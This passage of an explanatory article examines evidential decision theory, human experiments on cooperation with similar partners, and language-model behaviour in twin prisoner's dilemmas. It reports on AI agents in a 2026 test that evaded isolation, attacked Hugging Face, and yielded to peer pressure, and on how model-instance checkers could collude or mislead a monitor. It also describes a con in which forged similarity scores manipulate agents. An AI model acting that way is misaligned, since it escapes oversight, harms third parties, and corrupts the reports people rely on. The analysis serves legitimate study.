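That justifies some projection, but perhaps not enough to justify cooperating. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperation requires a Δ above about .43 if a match is equally likely whichever act a player chooses. The Δ for Neal's embezzler Alice would fall below .43 if she knew as much as she could learn from two earlier cases. Most adults know more than that about how people behave, so those who cooperate with strangers because of projection are probably projecting too strongly.

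*Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Acevedo and Krueger, 2005) found signs of this reasoning when people played against other people, but not when the opponent wasn't human. In the experiments in *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Krueger and Acevedo, 2007), players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate, whether or not they were concerned about their reputation. But expecting cooperation can also lead people to cooperate, since someone who already trusts her partner may not want to take advantage of him.

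The volunteer's dilemma helps to separate these possibilities. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) reports a version described to 250 students, in which a player who volunteers receives one imaginary electric shock. A player who declines receives none if the other volunteers and two if neither does, so someone who expects the other to volunteer does better by declining. In a further study of 703 people, those who volunteered tended to expect the other person to volunteer too. If people had formed an expectation first and then chosen their best response to it, the correlation would have been negative. When the experimenters told participants what to expect, participants leaned towards the opposite of the expected act, though less than they should have.

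Of the 250 students, 87 per cent would volunteer if the other player were their closest friend or relative, and 68 per cent if it were a distant acquaintance. Krueger and colleagues regard both rates as too high, but a follower of EDT might not. Volunteering always means one shock, and declining means 2p shocks on average, where p is the probability that both players make the same choice, so she should volunteer whenever p is above one half. A person might also volunteer just to spare a friend.

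### Before and after the other's move is known

An evidential reasoner has no reason to cooperate once she knows what the other player has done. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested people with and without this knowledge. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants played a set of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. In some games they learned the opponent's move before choosing, supposedly because luck had put them in a "bonus group".

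The cooperation rate was 3 per cent when players knew the other had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know the other's move. *Eristic reasoning* reports 444 participants, but this is probably the number of sets of games, since each person played several.

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) treats the pattern as a violation of the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a player who would defect after learning the other's move, whichever move it was, should also defect without knowing it. Ordinary kindness or fairness cannot explain the violation. A person who likes to repay cooperation would cooperate with a known cooperator, so the cooperation rate when the other's move is unknown should still lie between 3 and 16 per cent.

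Shafir and Tversky suggested that some people engage in *quasi-magical thinking*, which means acting as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. In ordinary magical thinking, by contrast, a gambler does believe that picturing a number will affect the roll of a die. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, links quasi-magical thinking to EDT and examines what happens when only some members of a large population think this way. The others always defect, so even a quasi-magical thinker can't expect more cooperators than there are people like her. If players of the small game met at random, more than half of them would have to think this way before any of them had reason to cooperate.

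*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) compares Shafir and Tversky's results with those of four later teams: Croson; Li and Taplin; Busemeyer and colleagues; and Hristova and Grinberg. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds another replication. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

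| | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shafir and Tversky** | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| **Croson** | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| **Li and Taplin** | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| **Busemeyer and colleagues** | 9 | 16 | 34 |
| **Hristova and Grinberg** | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| **Xin and colleagues** | 20 | 30 | 36 |

In all six studies, people cooperated most often when they did not know the other player's move, but the size of the effect varied a lot. The cooperation rate was higher than when they knew the other player had cooperated by 21 percentage points in the original study, 18 in Busemeyer and colleagues' study, and no more than 6 in the others.

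The pattern may not come from reasoning about the other player. Tversky and Shafir found a similar pattern in a gamble with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. After playing once, 69 per cent of those who knew they had won and 58 per cent of those who knew they had lost would play again, but only 37 per cent of those who didn't yet know the result. Evidential reasoning cannot explain the gambling result, because the decision to play again is no evidence about a gamble that is already over. People may find it hard to think through what they would do in each case. But the gambling result has been less consistent. In one of the two replications that Moreira and Wichert list, people who didn't know the result were about as willing to play again as people who knew they had lost.

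Xin and colleagues tried to find out what changes in a player's thinking between the three conditions. Each of their 72 students played 50 rounds in each condition and was told that every round was against a new anonymous partner, though the partners did not exist. The team used the students' choices and response times to estimate which act a student leaned towards at the start and how strongly further thought pushed her towards defecting. On average, students initially leaned towards cooperation about as much when the partner's move was unknown as when they knew the partner had cooperated. The difference between those two conditions therefore seems to arise because further thought favoured defection less strongly when the move was unknown. Evidential reasoning would have this effect, but so would a failure to think the problem through.

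More precise predictions might help separate such explanations. In the supplement to *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) prove that their formal model of players who reason this way is distinct from standard models of altruism, reciprocity and dislike of inequality in prisoner's dilemmas.

### Fischer's similarity threshold

None of these experiments with known and unknown moves varied how similar the players were. Similarity is central to Fischer's theory of *subjective expected relative similarity*, in which a player estimates the probability that she and the other player will choose alike, and cooperates if it exceeds the threshold that EDT sets for p. This rule and EDT agree as long as she thinks a match is equally likely whether she cooperates or defects.

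In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) tested the theory on 504 students, who each played one round of one game. Before playing, the two players in each pair sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. They saw each other's answers to the last six. Each then went to a separate cubicle, wrote down a choice and sealed it in an envelope. They rated how closely the other's thinking resembled their own only after sealing their choices.

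In an experiment, 140 students played two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In both, T was 20, R was 16 and S was 1. When P was 4, the threshold was .61 and 73.6 per cent cooperated. When P was 12, the threshold was .83 and 43.5 per cent cooperated. This fits the theory, but raising P also increases what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, from 3 points to 11. That larger loss could discourage cooperation even in someone who never thinks about similarity.

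Among students who rated the other player in the upper half of the similarity scale, 64.5 per cent cooperated, compared with 46.8 per cent of those who gave lower ratings. Because the students rated similarity after choosing, some cooperators may have judged the other player similar to justify their choice. The ratings are also hard to treat as probabilities. The threshold for cooperating is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, so players who put the chance of a match below one half should all have defected, yet nearly half of those who gave low ratings cooperated.

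Experiments that manipulate similarity avoid the problem of timing. Fischer had earlier done this with 215 undergraduates, who cooperated at the following rates.

| Threshold for p | Less similar partner | More similar partner |
|---|---|---|
| **.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **.80** | 25% | 34% |

Similarity affected cooperation more in the game with the lower threshold. In another of his experiments, it had more effect in the game with the higher threshold, where cooperation rose from 40 to 70 per cent, compared with 67 to 80 per cent in the other game. The evidence that perceived similarity increases cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence that people compare similarity with a threshold.

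### Twins, groups and liking

Real twins resemble each other much more than these students did. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) studied 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, as they played a prisoner's dilemma. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously.

An identical twin's choice may well be better evidence of the other twin's choice, but the twins played repeated rounds, so each could reward cooperation and punish defection. They may also care more about each other, as we would expect from kin selection. Even a single round would not remove these influences, because twins can talk about the game and share their winnings afterwards.

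The same difficulty arises with unrelated people. In one experiment in *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, 96 people, mainly students in Bonn and Erfurt, cooperated more with partners from their own university than with partners from the other. They also expected partners from their own university to cooperate more, and the favouritism grew over the rounds. Projection could explain this, but so could loyalty to the group or the hope that partners would cooperate in return.

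Similarity can also affect how much people care about a partner. Park and Schaller used reaction times to show that people automatically associate kinship with people who share their attitudes. Froehlich, Dorrough and colleagues argue in *Similarity predicts cross-national social preferences* (2021) that people use similarity to decide how much weight to give the interests of people from other countries. In an experiment in *Intergroup similarity, reciprocity expectations and inter-group helping* (FernUniversität in Hagen), the effect of similarity on people's willingness to help another group depended on whether they expected help in return.

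An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying both the partner's similarity and whether the player knows the partner's move. If people cooperate with similar partners because they treat their own choice as evidence of the partner's, similarity should increase cooperation only when they don't know the move. If they cooperate because they like similar partners, similarity should still increase cooperation when they do know it.

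## When do copies of an AI system really face this dilemma?

AI systems, unlike people, often meet copies of themselves. According to Kundu and colleagues, agents that deal with one another commonly run on the same model or on models from one family, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones. Such agents face a twin prisoner's dilemma only if their interests conflict, neither can influence the other's choice, and each has some reason to treat its own choice as evidence of the other's.

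### What instances share

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. All instances of a model have the same weights, so they share whatever habits of reasoning the training produced, but they can differ in other ways.

| What may differ | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| **Random sampling** | Two instances may answer the same prompt differently |
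| **Prompt and memory** | One instance may have a reason to defect that the other lacks |
| **Tools and surrounding software** | One instance may know more, or have more options |
| **User's goal** | The instances may be working towards the same result or opposed ones |

Kundu and colleagues count two agents as exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, prompt, surrounding software and quantization (the rounding of weights to save memory). Sampling also matters, because a model gives each possible next word a probability and the software usually picks one at random. Identical inputs would produce identical answers if the software always picked the most probable word or used the same random numbers for both instances.

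Different models can also be near copies. Meulemans and colleagues point out that systems with separate origins may arrive at similar solutions because they faced similar tasks.

### Whose payoff counts

Suppose one user runs two instances on a single project, and both aim only at the project's success. If all the points in the small game go to the project, it gets 4 when both instances cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Each instance adds a point by cooperating, whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominant and there is no dilemma.

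Such instances may still fail to help each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put agents in an environment where they lost nothing by helping each other and told them to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. No agent had anything to gain by withholding help, so a prisoner's dilemma cannot explain the failure.

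Instances that act for rivals can face a real dilemma. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a report on training the language model Kimi K2.6, describes two stalls selling the same goods at a fair. A separate instance of the model runs each stall, and both instances read the same instructions. Each must hold its price or slash it without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. This is the small game with one point subtracted from every payoff, so under EDT an instance should hold its price only if Δ is above one half.

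The dilemma disappears if training has made the model care enough about both vendors, just as it disappears for a player who cares enough about her copy.

The dilemma may also disappear if the marketplace lets agents make agreements or build a relationship. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes tests of six language models on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation. The models averaged 0.07 in one-shot games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on each player's actions. Contracts and repeated play give even agents that follow CDT a reason to cooperate, so similarity matters most where neither is available.

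### Two draws from one policy

If the two vendors have identical prompts and the software samples their answers separately, both have the same probability of cooperating, r, but they may still act differently.

An instance might know r, for example because someone has run the model on this prompt many times. In that case Δ is zero, as it is for a player who knows how often strangers cooperate, so EDT recommends defecting in both the small game and Lewis's game.

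Now suppose it doesn't know r and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before it chooses, the probability that it will cooperate is the average of r, which is 1/2. The probability that both will cooperate is the average of r², which is 1/3. Given that it cooperates, the other therefore cooperates with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Given that it defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/3, by the same reasoning, so Δ is 1/3.

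| | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Small game** | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| **Lewis's game** | $666,667 | $334,333 |

Under EDT, the instance should defect in the small game and cooperate in Lewis's. Other beliefs about r give other answers, because Δ is the variance of r divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of r. If the instance is sure that r is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, Δ is 1, as with an exact copy. One standard way of representing ignorance gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 than to middle values. Its average is one half and its variance is one eighth, so Δ is exactly one half and EDT is indifferent in the small game.

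Evidence about past behaviour weakens the correlation, as it does for Neal's embezzler Alice, and about a thousand earlier cases are enough to rule out cooperation even in Lewis's game. A person would struggle to collect that much evidence about her own choices, but a developer can easily run a model a thousand times.

If an instance knows only the model's *average* rate of cooperation, its choice can still be evidence about the choice of another instance with the same prompt, because r can vary from prompt to prompt and neither instance knows the rate for their shared prompt. The two are then like members of one of Neal's groups. But if someone picked the other instance's prompt separately at random, Δ is zero.

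### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

If the decision is instead about r itself, a developer who wants the instances to do well against each other in the small game should set r to 1. This doesn't depend on any view about evidence and causes, because the developer's choice of weights causally affects both instances, just as a commitment Ann makes before she is copied affects both copies.

An instance can't change the weights during a run. As with other near copies, what FDT recommends depends on whether the instance treats itself as setting either the reasoning that both runs share, and therefore r, or only the output of its own run. One reader of the Kimi report, who generally favours FDT, commented that FDT should probably recommend defecting here.

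Training sets the policy, but it may do so by rewarding individual acts. In the Kimi experiment, the model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer was scored by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely. In any mixed group, answers that defect score higher than answers that cooperate, as defectors do in a population paired at random. Training therefore favours defection until every answer defects, even though all of them would score higher if they all cooperated.

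This happens because the grading compares answers that all face the same mixture of opponents. The report notes that pairing the answers off can occasionally have the opposite effect. If two cooperators in a group of four are paired with each other, they score higher than the two defectors, and training reinforces cooperation. This is assortment again, but random pairing wouldn't produce it often enough for cooperation to win in the long run.

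### How far agreement carries over

Several teams have found that models from different companies behave alike. Kundu and colleagues cite Kim and others (2025) on errors, Jiang and others (2025) on creativity, and two 2026 papers, by Ballestero and others and by Potter and others, on strategic and cooperative decisions. In the Kimi report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were each asked a hundred times for the correct decision theory, and both chose FDT every time.

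Two models that name the same theory may apply it differently, or may not apply it when the question is about prices at a fair. Even a single model's answers can depend on wording. After the training just described, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no all 20 times.

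Agreement on ordinary test questions is an even weaker guide. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82 per cent of them even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right. Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models think alike, since accuracy can't explain them. But two models might give the same wrong answer about chemistry because they were trained on the same web pages, and still weigh their users' interests differently.

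Copies can agree often without having a high Δ, as can players who nearly always defect. Before its training, Kimi preferred CDT to EDT in 11.8 per cent of about a thousand sampled answers to one question, so two independent answers would agree about 79 per cent of the time. To estimate Δ for a real decision, a developer would have to present it to pairs of instances under many different prompts and check whether whatever changes one instance's choice also changes the other's.

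### Agents that gave up their own success

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased model. Each agent had its own task to pass, yet some risked failing it by running experiments to gather information for what they called the "collective".

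One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its chance. After others urged it on, it decided that its chance was probably close to zero anyway, because it expected to be disqualified. Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after a peer told it that the results would "save hundreds". A third weighed the small value of its experiment to the group against a risk of perhaps 20 per cent to its own task, and cancelled the experiment.

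These agents were instances of one model with separate tasks, but their behavior may not have been cooperation between copies in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up very little, so even slight concern for its peers would be enough to explain what it did. The agents could also talk to each other, make promises and apply pressure.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that OpenAI had trained the model with rewards shared across a group. If five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of correct answers among them, an agent gains by sacrificing its own answer whenever this adds more than one correct answer elsewhere. Agents might keep this habit after rewards stop being shared. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains agents to work together on the same task, but not that it used shared rewards, and METR's investigation did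 not cover training.

A reader's comment on that proposal suggests that the agents had simply learned to follow instructions from other agents. Sacrifices should depend on how much an agent thinks the group will gain if shared rewards explain them, but on how strongly other agents press for them if the reader is right. METR's cases include sacrifices of both kinds. The sociologist Or Rubin, quoted in i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), also thinks that the agents may have given in to pressure or learned from shared rewards, and adds that they may have imitated the many stories of solidarity in human writing.

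*Liquid Intelligence* discusses the idea that the agents cooperated because they knew they were dealing with copies, but finds it unconvincing. It suggests instead that such agents have no firm boundary between themselves and others, and so treat another agent's messages as part of their own work, though it calls this explanation unproven.

In the reasoning METR quotes, agents mention helping peers, obeying the group and having little left to lose, but none argues that others will make the same choice it does. This is only weak evidence against the copy explanation, since OpenAI allowed METR to publish just thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The timing is a stronger objection, because an agent that ends its run can't use anything its peers discover afterwards, so their later sacrifices don't benefit it. It already knows about the earlier sacrifices, and its own choice is no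 further evidence about them. EDT therefore gives a self-interested agent little reason to volunteer at that point, however similar the others are.

### Good bargains and collusion

Similarity between agents could be useful to the people they act for. Two neighbours might each have an agent that decides how much water to draw from a shared well. If both agents run on the same model and treat their choices as linked, each may draw less because it expects the other to do the same. Both neighbours would then keep their water without negotiating or enforcing a contract.

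The two vendors at the fair would benefit in the same way, but their customers would pay more. Holding the price is cooperation only from the vendors' point of view, and everyone else would call it price fixing. Tewolde therefore argues that people testing for cooperation should check who benefits and who is harmed, rather than treat more cooperation as safer.

Agents might also cooperate against their own users. Suppose two instances work for different companies and check each other's reports, and each wants its own report to pass. If each is lenient because it expects leniency in return, both reports pass and both companies get worse work. Blocking communication between the instances would not stop this, because twins can cooperate without it. Using a different model as the checker might help, though less if models from different companies reason alike.

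METR faced a version of this problem in its own investigation. It relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR did not notice any lying, but said it could not rule out that the instances reading the records had deliberately misled it.

Training models to follow CDT would remove one route to collusion. The Kimi report says this might make some ways of seizing power harder for dangerous systems. But it also says that dangerous systems that followed CDT would miss ways of avoiding the worst outcomes, and that instances within one company might be more likely to fight each other for control.

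## What do language models do when told they face a similar agent?

Training models to follow CDT would make a difference only if they would otherwise give some weight to correlation. Several recent experiments test whether they do, usually by telling the model in its prompt how similar the other player is to it and counting how often the model cooperates.

### Without information about similarity

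Recent models nearly always defect in a one-shot dilemma when the prompt asks them to maximise their own points and says nothing else about the other player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, one of which has the payoffs of the small game. The recent models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before answering.

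This does not show that the models follow CDT, because EDT also recommends defecting in the small game unless Δ exceeds one half. Nothing in the prompt suggests a correlation that strong.

Cooperation varies much more across a wider range of games, some of them repeated. In 38 such games, the cooperation rates of 25 models ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the same instruction about rationality had opposite effects on different model families. How one model behaves with a similar agent may therefore be a poor guide to how another model, or even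 its own successor, would behave.

### Similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the small game, with the two acts labelled A0 and A1. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, meaning that the two reason and reach conclusions similarly when they face the same strategic problem. They also told it that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent could see the similarity score too. This score ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step.

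| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Switches sharply from never to always |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Rises gradually from never to always |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Rises from never to always |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80, then falls to zero |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Never cooperates |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

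The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true rate is 70 per cent. Claude's fall from 70 per cent to zero is far too large to be chance, but small differences between the other models may be due to chance.

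Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Merely raising the subject may encourage cooperation, but cooperating here is not clearly a mistake. If a model considers every score equally likely, the average is 50, the score at which EDT is indifferent in the small game.

### What the models take the score to mean

Kundu and colleagues first tried a shorter prompt, telling the model only that it was some percentage similar to its opponent. The model interpreted this sometimes as a general resemblance, sometimes as a correlation between the two agents' answers, and sometimes as a chance that both agents were drawing from the same distribution. The longer wording removed most of this confusion, but it didn't specify what the other agent does when it doesn't match.

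Most often, the models assumed that the other agent would then defect, which puts the threshold in the small game at a score of 50. In a few answers, they assumed that it would do the opposite of their own choice, which raises the threshold to 75. At a score of 60, cooperating is worth 1.2 points on either assumption, but defecting is worth 1 point on the first and 1.8 on the second. Two models can therefore both follow EDT in their calculations and still choose differently. This may partly explain why the models switched somewhere between 60 and 80 instead of just above 50.

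Another reason may be that most of the models were set to reason only briefly. When Kundu and colleagues raised Gemini's reasoning effort to its highest setting, it defected at every score below 50 and cooperated at every score above it. At exactly 50, the two acts are equally good, and Kimi gave a reasonable argument for each. In one answer it cooperated because joint cooperation was achievable, and in another it defected because defecting would be safer if the score were slightly wrong.

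Claude Haiku's answers suggest why it stopped cooperating at the highest scores. At a score of 80, it calculated in one answer that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and it cooperated. In another, it argued that both agents would see that defecting dominates, so both would defect. At 100, it gave the second argument again, as did GPT-5.4 mini. A model that reasons this way predicts from the agents' similarity that the other will defect, but doesn't consider what the other would do if the model itself cooperated. The prediction becomes more convincing as the agents become more alike, so the model may cooperate less with an exact copy than with a near one.

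### The reasons they give

To analyse more of the written reasoning, Kundu and colleagues had another model search it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model in every setting, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of answers.

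People may cooperate with similar partners because they like them, but these answers give little sign that the models share this motive. However, what a model writes does not always reliably indicate what determined its choice, so observing how the choice changes with the problem is more informative.

### Changing the payoffs and the wording

Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten, which does not change EDT's threshold, made no real difference. Kundu and colleagues also raised the payoff for joint cooperation to 5 or 10, which lowers the threshold to a score of 20 or 10 respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then nearly always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10 and 30. GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated. Claude started cooperating at lower scores but still stopped at the highest ones.

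When the payoffs changed, the three models' thresholds moved roughly as far as the calculation requires. Simply associating the word "similar" with cooperation would not explain such a large shift. A larger benefit might make cooperation more attractive for other reasons, but those would not necessarily produce a shift of this size. When the prompt ranked the four outcomes without giving numbers, the models usually supplied the small game's payoffs themselves and calculated with those.

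Changes in wording should not affect such a calculation, but they changed how some models behaved. When Kundu and colleagues replaced "70 per cent similar" with "30 per cent different", for example, Gemini behaved much as before and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero, and Claude defected at every score.

### More players and other games

Cooperation also fell in the three-player public-goods game. Gemini still cooperated at high rates at scores of 60 and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

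Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models contributed less because, at a score of 50, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both other players will follow. That would be a poor reason in this game. Each extra contribution is worth the same to a player however many others contribute, so only the expected number of contributions matters, and the threshold is still 50. The models that calculated well with two players seem to have done worse with three.

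Low scores mattered more in the stag hunt, where two hunters get 5 points each if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 3. Most models hunted the stag when the prompt did not mention similarity, but were less likely to do so when the score was low. This makes sense if a low score suggests that the other hunter will choose differently.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 10 points. When the prompt put the drivers' similarity at 0, Gemma always went straight and Gemini did so 30 per cent of the time. The reasoning was that a completely different driver would swerve. But if two instances of Gemma were both given a similarity of 0, they would reason alike and crash.

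### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score is useful only if it is evidence of how the other agent will choose. To see whether the models took this into account, Kundu and colleagues told them which test the score supposedly came from. The tests included moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire, an expert-level exam, a survey of career interests with items such as driving a bus, and the small game itself. The prompt described the test and asked the model to think hard about how much it mattered.

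The choice of test had little effect, even when the score came from comparing two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls generated independently of the agents. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated at a score of 100 about 25 per cent of the time in one case and 67 per cent in the other. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

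Claude's behaviour also changed when the prompt named a test. Its cooperation now rose with the similarity score and stayed high at scores above 60. The earlier sharp drop in cooperation at scores near 100 therefore depended on the prompt and did not reflect a settled view about copies.

Kundu and colleagues next calculated real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models, and let the models play each other after seeing only the score. In one version, the score was the proportion of test questions on which the two models agreed. In another, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were. The table shows the average payoff, which would be 1 if every model defected and 2 if every model cooperated.

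| Test | Score from agreement between answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Expert-level exam** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers on the exam, so similarity scores based on agreement were low and almost all the models defected. When the models read each other's reasoning on the same exam, they judged one another to be very similar and mostly cooperated. The models and the game were the same in both cases, so whether they cooperated depended largely on how similarity was measured.

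High scores could also be misleading. Except for scores based on agreement in the exam, all pairs of models scored between 62 and 99 per cent, including pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every stated score in the main experiment. A partner that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high score would get nothing from it if it defected in the same way.

### The same model, or the same reasoning?

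Models may cooperate more with an agent described as another instance of themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite Long and Teplica (2025), who found that contributions to a repeated public-goods game changed when the prompt described the other player as the same model rather than as another AI agent. Such a change could come from a model's loyalty to its own kind, an expectation that the other instance will choose the same way, or, because the game was repeated, an expectation about how that instance will respond in later rounds.

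Za and colleagues tested the effects of identity and correlation separately. The model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with another instance of itself whose choices were correlated. Cooperation depended on the inference that the two would choose alike, which is also all that matters under EDT, though not under FDT.

In practice, agents would often have to infer such a correlation from behaviour. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either a full record of their earlier games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same other characters. Agents that planned optimally settled consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

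Meulemans and colleagues explain this with their theory of embedded agents, in which an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that a similar partner will do the same. This cooperation does not depend on a score supplied by the experimenter, so suggestion is a less likely explanation than in the experiments that stated one. But a record of past games can also encourage cooperation in other ways. Two agents that have treated each other well may simply keep doing so. A record of games against other characters avoids that problem but can still make a partner look trustworthy.

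### Which theory do more capable models favour?

Researchers can also ask models about decision theory directly, and in 2025 Oesterheld, Cooper and others published a set of questions for doing so. Some have an agreed answer and test whether a model can work out the consequences of a situation. One asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she faces a predictor whose boxes are transparent. Others ask for the model's own view, such as whether exact copies should cooperate if one chooses first and the other cannot see its choice. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tend to give answers more favourable to EDT, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

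This does not conflict with the defection in *CoopEval*, where the prompts gave no reason to expect a match.

The trend could equally be towards FDT, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all the questions. Emery Cooper, who co-wrote the question set, found 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, excluding those whose answers also depend on something else. In her view, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of these, so Opus 4.7 was departing from both. One of the 13 resembled the case of the gene that makes people chew gum. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, although both theories favour the equivalent of chewing (EDT because of the tickle defence). These departures look more like inconsistency than a settled preference for FDT.

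One question she left aside was whether an AI assistant *must* warn the programmer when it notices that a program will produce an agent inclined towards CDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but a model could give it for reasons unrelated to which theory it prefers.

Of Anthropic's later system cards, the one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, 2026) has a section on decision theory, but those for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 do not. It is unclear how well a model's answers to questions about decision theory predict what it does in a game, where it has to notice for itself that such a question arises.

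### Reasoning, memory or suggestion?

The models may have learned how to respond from texts about the puzzle. They clearly recognised the game. The prompts in Kundu and colleagues' main experiment labelled the acts A0 and A1, but the models' answers mention dominant strategies and Nash equilibria, and one of Gemini's answers derives its threshold using the letters T, R and P. The models' training data probably includes arguments for cooperating with a copy.

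A model that learned an argument from a text may still reason with it, however. Applying a textbook formula for p to new payoffs takes reasoning, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did roughly that when the benefit of cooperating rose. But they struggled when there were three players, and Gemma also struggled with the word "different", which suggests that they could not apply the argument equally well in every case.

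Suggestion probably played a part too. The prompt introduced the similarity score with the words "Here is the twist", which implies that the score should matter. Calculation and suggestion can also work together. Gemini may calculate correctly that a score of 80 favours cooperation without questioning whether coin tosses could justify the score.

A record of past games would be a better test than a ready-made similarity score, especially if the record shows players matching often only because nearly all of them defected. A model that works out Δ from such a record will defect, while one that responds to the high rate of matching will cooperate. As with people, experimenters could also reveal the other agent's move before the model chooses, while leaving the similarity score in the prompt.

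The difference matters for agents that deal with strangers. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate these agents with fabricated similarity scores. If a seller's agent always defects but presents a forged score of 90, a buyer's agent that accepts the score will cooperate and get nothing, while the seller's agent gets 3 points. An agent that follows EDT would have to check the score to discover the forgery, and would then have no reason to cooperate.
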